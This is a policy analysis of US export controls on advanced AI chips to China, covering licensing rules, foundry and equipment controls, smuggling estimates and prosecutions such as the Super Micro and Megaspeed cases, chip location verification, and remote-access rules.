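The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaces the worldwide licence requirement with one for five additional countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence there if they meet certain reporting requirements. BIS can add other countries, and it threatens to impose import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion. The new rule burdens far fewer buyers than the old one would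 have, but smugglers can move to an unlisted country and operate there until BIS adds it.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory. It is almost seven times as powerful as the H20, measured by TPP. BIS had reviewed licence applications for such chips with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse nearly all of them. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The B200 is far over the limit, but AMD's MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

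An exporter has to certify several things in its application:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and the Chinese order won't delay American ones or take foundry capacity from them.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American users, it may send China half a million.
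- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment before it leaves.
- The Chinese buyer will check its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and keep out military and blacklisted users.

Because of the laboratory test, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government put a 25% tariff on them at the same time. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects its share as a tax on imports. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in sales that another part of it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

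Laboratories can check a chip's performance, and Nvidia's books can show whether it has respected the 50% cap. The promises about users are much harder to verify, because they depend on a Chinese company's conduct inside China. Citing recent enforcement cases, Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a customer's assurances don't outweigh other signs of a violation.

#### Approved and shipped

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

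Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. McGuire called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. For those buyers, the fairer criticism is that the Commerce Department approved companies the Pentagon was about to blacklist.

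These figures are for permissions, and very few of the chips seem to have reached China. By May 2026 about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) describes large orders in the published records, including those for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, that were still marked "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

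Counting the 879,000 as Chinese computing power is therefore a large mistake. But the approvals show how much the government was willing to let through, and only later decisions by buyers and sellers kept deliveries low.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

China can also get advanced chips by having a foreign foundry make them to a Chinese design. Huawei has been unable to do this legally since 2020, when the United States cut it off from foundries that use American technology. In October 2024 researchers examined a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found that TSMC had made the main die inside it. (A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, before packaging.)

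According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025.

Huawei's later 910C uses two such dies, so three million would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors, though some dies are always faulty and each processor also needs scarce HBM. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, the dies from this one customer would equal more than seven years of Huawei's production.

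#### What BIS asked of foundries

TSMC was supposed to find out whether a customer's chip exceeded the performance limits. From late 2023, BIS told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence. For chips with fewer transistors, the foundry had to rely mostly on the customer's description.

In its January 2025 rule, BIS admitted that this had not worked. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits. A customer can also order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something much more powerful. Some contracts forbid the foundry to examine the design files, and a chip's performance is hard to calculate even with them.

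TSMC could still have been more suspicious. It had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 before the American ban, and now a little-known company was ordering millions of advanced dies. But under the older rules, a foundry had a plausible defence if it accepted a customer's word, and looking too closely risked offending the customer.

American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and TSMC has faced a possible penalty of $1 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP still described the penalty as "potential" in its 2026 report.

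#### Changing the presumption

The January 2025 rule presumed that logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, were controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry showed otherwise. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer.) A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if the designer qualified as "authorized" because it was from Taiwan or certain friendly countries and agreed to report on its orders. It could also do so if it or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule set a somewhat higher limit for later years for chips without HBM.

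BIS had moved from performance to transistor counts, which are easier for a foundry to check. But the House Select Committee on the CCP pointed out that a Chinese designer could stay just under the new transistor threshold and still get a chip that exceeded the export limits. A rough calculation supports this. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the export limit of 4,800.

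The November 2026 rule largely closes that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule narrows the foundries' options based on where the designer is located and where its parent company is headquartered. For designers linked to China, other countries of concern or the five newly controlled countries, a transistor count is generally no longer enough; the designer itself must have approved or authorized status.

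Front companies can still hide who owns a designer, and the rule also affects companies that nobody suspects. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Even a company in a friendly country now has to apply for approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, honest designers could lose access to their foundries.

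### Chipmaking machines

The most lasting way to limit Chinese chips is to withhold the machines that make them. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP considers this the most successful of the controls, because China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

Washington restricted the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines more narrowly. Many of the restrictions, which date from October 2022 and which BIS revised a year later, apply to particular Chinese factories rather than the whole country. Other factories could keep buying, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Chinese spending on foreign chipmaking equipment and services reached $38 billion that year. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the main suppliers'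 top customers.

A factory can make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. This is slow and wastes more chips, but it works well enough for phones and some AI processors. The committee cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. American officials can hardly check where a machine has ended up, because visits need Chinese permission, can take months to arrange and are escorted.

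Controls on named factories also tend to come late. The committee mentions Huali Microelectronics' Shanghai plant, which was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line while it was still not on the Entity List. By the time the allies agree that the plant is advanced, it may have all the machines it needs. A surge in orders from factories that claim to make only older chips is a useful warning, and in this case the sales figures were available for years.

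A ban on sales to all of China would be easier to enforce but would cost the manufacturers a lot. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills would write stricter limits into law. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, concerns chips. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution. This power would be weak, because a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution.

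The version now heading for a vote is simpler. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December 2026 that it aims to bar sales of Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Blackwell generation includes the B200 and is one generation newer than the H200.

The MATCH Act directs American officials to negotiate with allies for stricter controls on chipmaking machines, and to impose those controls on foreign companies if the talks fall short. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. That would have quickly hurt chipmakers there, because the machines need constant repairs, parts and software updates. Legislators have since softened the bill, so companies would instead need American permission to service the machines.

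Both bills are going into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed. As of early December, neither chamber had voted on the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing, but the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

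Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is under investigation for diverting chips to China. The investigation alone can't settle whether the bills set their limits in the right place.

### Do the controls build up Chinese rivals?

Huang has argued for years that the controls are counterproductive. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In his view, Chinese companies that can't rely on American chips buy from Huawei, which uses the money to develop better ones. Chinese programmers also stop using CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers know, which makes them harder for Nvidia to win back.

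The industry also argues that it needs foreign customers to pay for research. The American chip makers' trade association told BIS that overseas markets provide more than 80% of US semiconductor sales (SIA, 2024). That figure covers all foreign countries and every kind of chip, so it doesn't show how much research depends on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026.

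Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. It announced the goal in 2015 and repeated it in its 2017 AI strategy. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said that the purpose of importing chips "is to catch up better". The House Select Committee says China uses domestic chips for simpler work and wants the H200 for its best models. If so, selling China more chips would help it while its own are too few and too weak, but would not persuade it to stop making them.

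The production figures favour the supporters for now. The official estimate for 2025 was 200,000 chips, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even that would be fewer chips in a year than BIS approved for export to China in six months. CXMT, Huawei's main domestic supplier of HBM, has not reached mass production. These production limits make it hard for Huawei to sell more chips in Nvidia's absence.

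Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Guaranteed customers make it worthwhile for Chinese companies to invest in factories, memory and software that would otherwise struggle against Nvidia. The success of that investment depends mainly on chipmaking equipment. If China can't buy or build good lithography machines, Huawei will have plenty of customers but too few chips to sell them. But if Chinese manufacturers keep getting equipment despite the export controls, the chip controls will have given them a protected home market just as they became able to supply it.

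## Finding chips that have been resold or smuggled

Licensing rules for AI chips mostly apply when the chips are sold or shipped. Months later, a buyer in a permitted country can unplug a server and send it to China in a plain box without telling the seller. Investigators usually find such diversion by noticing an inconsistency about the buyer, such as a data centre with far too little electricity for the machines the buyer ordered.

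### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip changes hands several times. Nvidia sells processors to a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, which typically puts eight of them in one machine. The builder sells the machine to a distributor or a data-centre company, and a freight company delivers it. Someone at each stage could notice a problem.

| Stage | Who should check | What they should find out |
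|---|---|---|
| A chip designer supplies a server builder | The chip designer | Which serial numbers went to which builder, and for which final customer |
| The builder takes an order | The builder and any distributor | Who owns the buyer, and whether it has a building with enough power |
| The server leaves the country | The exporter, the freight company and customs | Whether the goods match the paperwork and the address is a real data centre |
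| The server arrives | The builder, the chip designer and BIS | Whether the machines with those serial numbers are there and running |
| The owner resells or moves it | The owner | Whether the move needs a licence |

The ownership check matters because the licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates for sellers that the requirement covers a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, if its ultimate parent is in a restricted country.

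The last stage is the weakest, because an owner who plans to smuggle a server won't apply for a licence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. BIS could then ask the most recent owner where a chip had gone.

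BIS can also visit the buyer, either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. These end-use checks need the host government's cooperation. If BIS can't confirm that a company is what it claims to be, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which limits what exporters may send there. Since October 2022, BIS policy has been to use that list when a host government blocks a check for 60 days, and to move towards adding the company to the Entity List after another 60.

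### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published figures are extrapolations from known cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In one of the two pathways it modeled, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, order large numbers of chips directly from server builders, and divert some of them.

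Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip with twice the H100's processing speed counts as two H100-equivalents. The paper reaches its estimate by calculating the same quantity in two ways.

The first estimate starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. For every 100,000 smuggled chips that investigators know about, the true total is 125,000 if they detect 80% of smuggled chips, 400,000 if they detect a quarter, and a million if they detect a tenth. Epoch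 AI's central assumption is that they detect about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

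The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The combined range is narrower than either method's own range, partly because it averages the two. The methods' own lower bounds are 180,000 and 230,000. Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion, so a single acquittal or innocent explanation could change the result considerably.

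The table gives Epoch AI's reported medians and 90% ranges. The ChinaTalk estimate is by its analyst Aqib Zakaria, who built on the CNAS figure.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
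| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But the two countries' figures can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as when only one of them counts goods that pass through a third port.

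If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. People who think the controls are futile can point to that figure, and to a 2024 Financial Times report, cited by CNAS, that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Supporters can point out that smuggled servers have sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could easily get the same machines legally. The estimated smuggled total is also only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling has therefore been large enough to help Chinese developers a great deal, but has given them far less computing power than an open market would have.

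### Operation Gatekeeper

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Attorney's office in Houston made the case public that December under the name Operation Gatekeeper. It said that Hsu and the company had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and investigators traced more than $50 million of his funding to China.

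The $160 million includes attempted smuggling. From this case, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, according to the plea agreement. At about $30,000 each, they would be worth $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

Prosecutors charged two other men and allege that one man's network bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to have customers in the United States, Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a nonexistent company, and the shipping papers described the goods as adapters and similar parts.

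Because the chips were in American warehouses, the first sale wasn't an export and needed no licence. A seller that checks only its foreign customers would have missed that sale. CNAS mentions smugglers who labelled shipments as tea or toys, so a freight company that compares a parcel's weight and insured value with its description might catch some of them.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the American server builder Super Micro in 1993. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the charges against him, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, who was then a fugitive, and an outside broker. Fortune (2026) reports that neither Super Micro nor its chief executive, Charles Liang, is a defendant. The three men are presumed innocent, and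 what follows is the prosecutors' account.

Liaw and the manager told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents persuaded Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was keeping the servers for itself.

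Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers during 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Neither figure is the total that reached China. The indictment says Company-1 sent on most of the servers it ordered, which would mean more than $1.25 billion worth, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

#### The dummy servers

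Super Micro audited Company-1's warehouse in August 2025. The real machines were already gone, so the defendants filled the building with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate removing serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas. Nuclear inspectors have long watched for dummy fuel assemblies, but chip companies have less experience with customers who build fakes.

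An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can't tell replicas from real machines. Turning the machines on would have exposed the replicas immediately. Recent Nvidia chips also contain a secret digital key, so an inspector can verify a chip's identity by supplying a random number for it to sign.

The inspector should also choose serial numbers at random from the seller's records, because the machines on display may be the only ones left. If a fraction f of the servers has gone, the chance of finding at least one missing after n random picks is

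1 − (1 − f)^n

If half the servers were missing, checking ten at random would reveal at least one missing server 99.9% of the time. If only 5% were missing, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding one.

#### The electricity bill

A seller could have become suspicious without visiting the warehouse at all. Suppose each server cost $350,000 and draws 10 kilowatts:

1. $2.5 billion ÷ $350,000 = about 7,100 servers.
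2. 7,100 servers × 10 kW = about 71 megawatts.
3. Adding a third for cooling and other losses gives about 95 megawatts.

The result depends on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates the purchases at about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers, which would need about 133 megawatts by the same method. The servers diverted in those few weeks of 2025 alone would have needed about 19 megawatts.

A site of 95 megawatts has its own substation, a contract with an electricity company and, usually, a planning file. According to the indictment, Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. Prosecutors have not published how many megawatts it had. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance telling exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for its order. Company-1 had been ordering servers since 2024.

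A mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, because honest companies also buy servers before their buildings are ready. But the seller can ask for the electricity contract and hold back the next shipment until the buyer provides it. Orders worth $2.5 billion give a salesman a strong reason not to ask, so it's better if someone whose pay doesn't depend on the sale makes that decision.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and until recently an Nvidia partner, began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese game company 7Road. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's chief executive. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 chips. Its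 suppliers should have looked closely at a young company with recent Chinese origins that was buying on that scale.

Renting these chips to Chinese customers was legal if the machines stayed outside China, and the investigation concerns whether they did. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to some 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia hadn't visited, or may have arrived after the count, so Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. But if 37% of the machines were missing, checking ten machines picked at random from the sales records would have had a 99% chance of revealing at least one missing.

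The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the Megaspeed case in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The timeline doesn't give the result of the visit. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

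Nvidia's list could stop only its own sales. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it, and that he asked whether the ban had covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. A server builder that already had Nvidia chips could also have sold to Megaspeed without knowing about the ban. An Entity List notice is public and binds every supplier, but BIS didn't issue one until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's decision.

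The case became a scandal earlier that month, when news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China calls groundless. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The reported affair matters for export control because it raises the question of whether Megaspeed got gentler treatment. Democratic lawmakers are examining how much influence Nvidia had over the Commerce Department's investigation.

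The delay may also have had less to do with Megaspeed than with policy towards China. Before that November, Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that the government had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix. McGuire complained that the notice lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS told Gulf News (*Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*) that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

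Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The listing required only "reasonable cause to believe" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), not a conviction. BIS therefore had no need to wait for the criminal case, which makes the seventeen-month delay harder to justify.

### What Huang told the Senate

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

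Jensen Huang argued that Nvidia had complied with the law and that the supply chain is too complicated for one company to follow. He said the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after somebody blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. He also announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on export controls.

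KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Representative Brian Mast, who accused Huang of "willful blindness" after a closed session that week. Mast thought Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker. House members also said that Teter had contradicted Huang. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but an unnamed person familiar with the matter told reporters that investigators don't regard the company as a target.

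The supply chain does limit what Nvidia can see, as the Super Micro indictment shows. Super Micro's compliance staff dealt with Company-1 directly and still faced forged records and fake machines, according to prosecutors. But Huang's argument is weaker for Megaspeed, because Nvidia was one of its suppliers and had counted machines at its sites. A blocked inspection is also strong evidence in itself. Nvidia was right to stop selling, and the same evidence would have been useful to every other supplier.

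### Checking a location by signal delay

A company can check remotely where chips are instead of sending people to look at servers. The position a chip reports is easy to fake, so the proposed methods measure how long the chip takes to respond to a query.

The check uses a trusted server at a known place, say Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

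maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds over fibre in 4 milliseconds is at most 400 km away. It could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and would need at least 26 milliseconds. Radio links are faster, but even at the speed of light through air the limit would be 600 km. Relaying the query from Singapore to Shenzhen doesn't help a smuggler, who can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster.

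A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be in China, the network may be busy, or the cable may take a long detour. Trusted servers therefore have to be close to the chips they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it had not crossed the border.

Some chips won't respond, either because their owners keep them off the internet for security or because a smuggler has disconnected them. Inspectors can't tell these cases apart from the check alone, but it gives them a short list of machines to inspect in person. The check also has to be repeated, since an owner could move a chip the day after it passes. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

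Measuring the delay also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A server that has never left Malaysia would pass every test even if a customer in Beijing rented it over the internet and used it all day.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, which is now part of the package going into the annual defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, it would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting 180 days after it becomes law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't or been tampered with. The Commerce Department would also study stronger mechanisms.

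CNAS argues that BIS could make periodic proof of location a condition of an export licence without a new law. CNAS prefers a software method, which could also cover chips that customers already own, if those chips contain a suitable key.

Nvidia has developed its own version, Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, the company described it as an optional service that helped customers monitor the temperature, power use and location of their machines. Huang now presents it as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, and KIOS reports that Nvidia has begun requiring customers to use tracking software. The requirement will work only if server builders also impose it on their own customers, who don't buy directly from Nvidia.

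Chip makers' most serious objection to compulsory tracking is about security. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued that hidden access and remote shutdown switches would be a gift to hackers. The usual reply is that a location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number. This is a good answer for the basic check but a weaker one for the stronger mechanisms that the Commerce Department would study. Export-grade encryption left American websites vulnerable, which is a good reason to keep the basic check separate from those mechanisms.

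The second objection is that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking functions in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. Supporters reply that buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf have no comparable alternative yet, and that proof of location might get them licences faster. Nvidia's own decision to require tracking also makes it harder for the company to argue that customers won't accept it.

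Others doubt that it will catch serious smugglers, who can disconnect the machines. But if a thousand servers stopped responding, the seller would know within days and could refuse the buyer's next order. In the Super Micro case, where the orders allegedly continued for more than a year, an early warning might have prevented most of the diversion. It would not help with the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

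### Who follows up

BIS has few people to act on warnings. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle all types of export controls, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. For years a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region where most of the alleged diversion took place.

In June 2025, the White House asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. The spending law of January 2026 raised it by 23%, to $235 million for that fiscal year. Only part of this pays for enforcement. CNAS put the enforcement budget at about $55 million a year and estimated that smugglers had made $140 million from just three cases reported in the press.

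The Department of Justice says that prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden years. The penalties cover every kind of export case, so their rise is weak evidence about chip enforcement. Charges also tend to come late. Prosecutors say Company-1 had been buying servers since 2024, but the Super Micro indictment came in March 2026.

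More money would pay for more inspectors, but BIS has also left information unused. It opened its Megaspeed investigation two years before it blacklisted the company. The November 2026 rule will add to the workload, because staff will have to review the licence applications for the five newly controlled countries.

CNAS also recommends paying informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. Those penalties have totaled at least $7 billion since 2011. CNAS would add a right for private individuals to sue export violators and keep part of the proceeds. Insiders warned the authorities early about both A. Q. Khan and Toshiba Machine, even though they had little to gain and one of them, Frits Veerman, risked his job. Filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers takes many people,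 and a reward would give each of them a reason to report it.

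## Controlling computing power that is rented, not bought

A company in Shanghai that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its program and training data, and train a model on the chips there. It then downloads the finished model. The chips never leave Malaysia, but the company gets the same model it would have had if it owned them.

### Why renting escaped the export rules

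BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice mattered little in 2009 because nobody was renting thousands of AI chips.

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. The rule covered purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But it didn't mention renting, and a Chinese company could apparently rent chips that somebody else owned.

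BIS now says that "for an entity" always covered a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power remotely. If BIS is right, some rentals that the industry treated as legal were violations. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review calls the claim retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers it contestable. Data-centre operators can fairly object that BIS's published advice implied the opposite.

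### How much China rents

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Business Standard. The 2027 figure will be too high if the new American rule works.

A single contract can be very large. ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia, with 36,000 B200 chips, would be more than a hundred times the new rule's limit.

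Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can't legally be sold to China. If he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones, but his claim doesn't establish which.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so it took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule controls renting mainly by controlling chip shipments. A supplier needs a licence to send the chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide too much computing power to companies from restricted countries.

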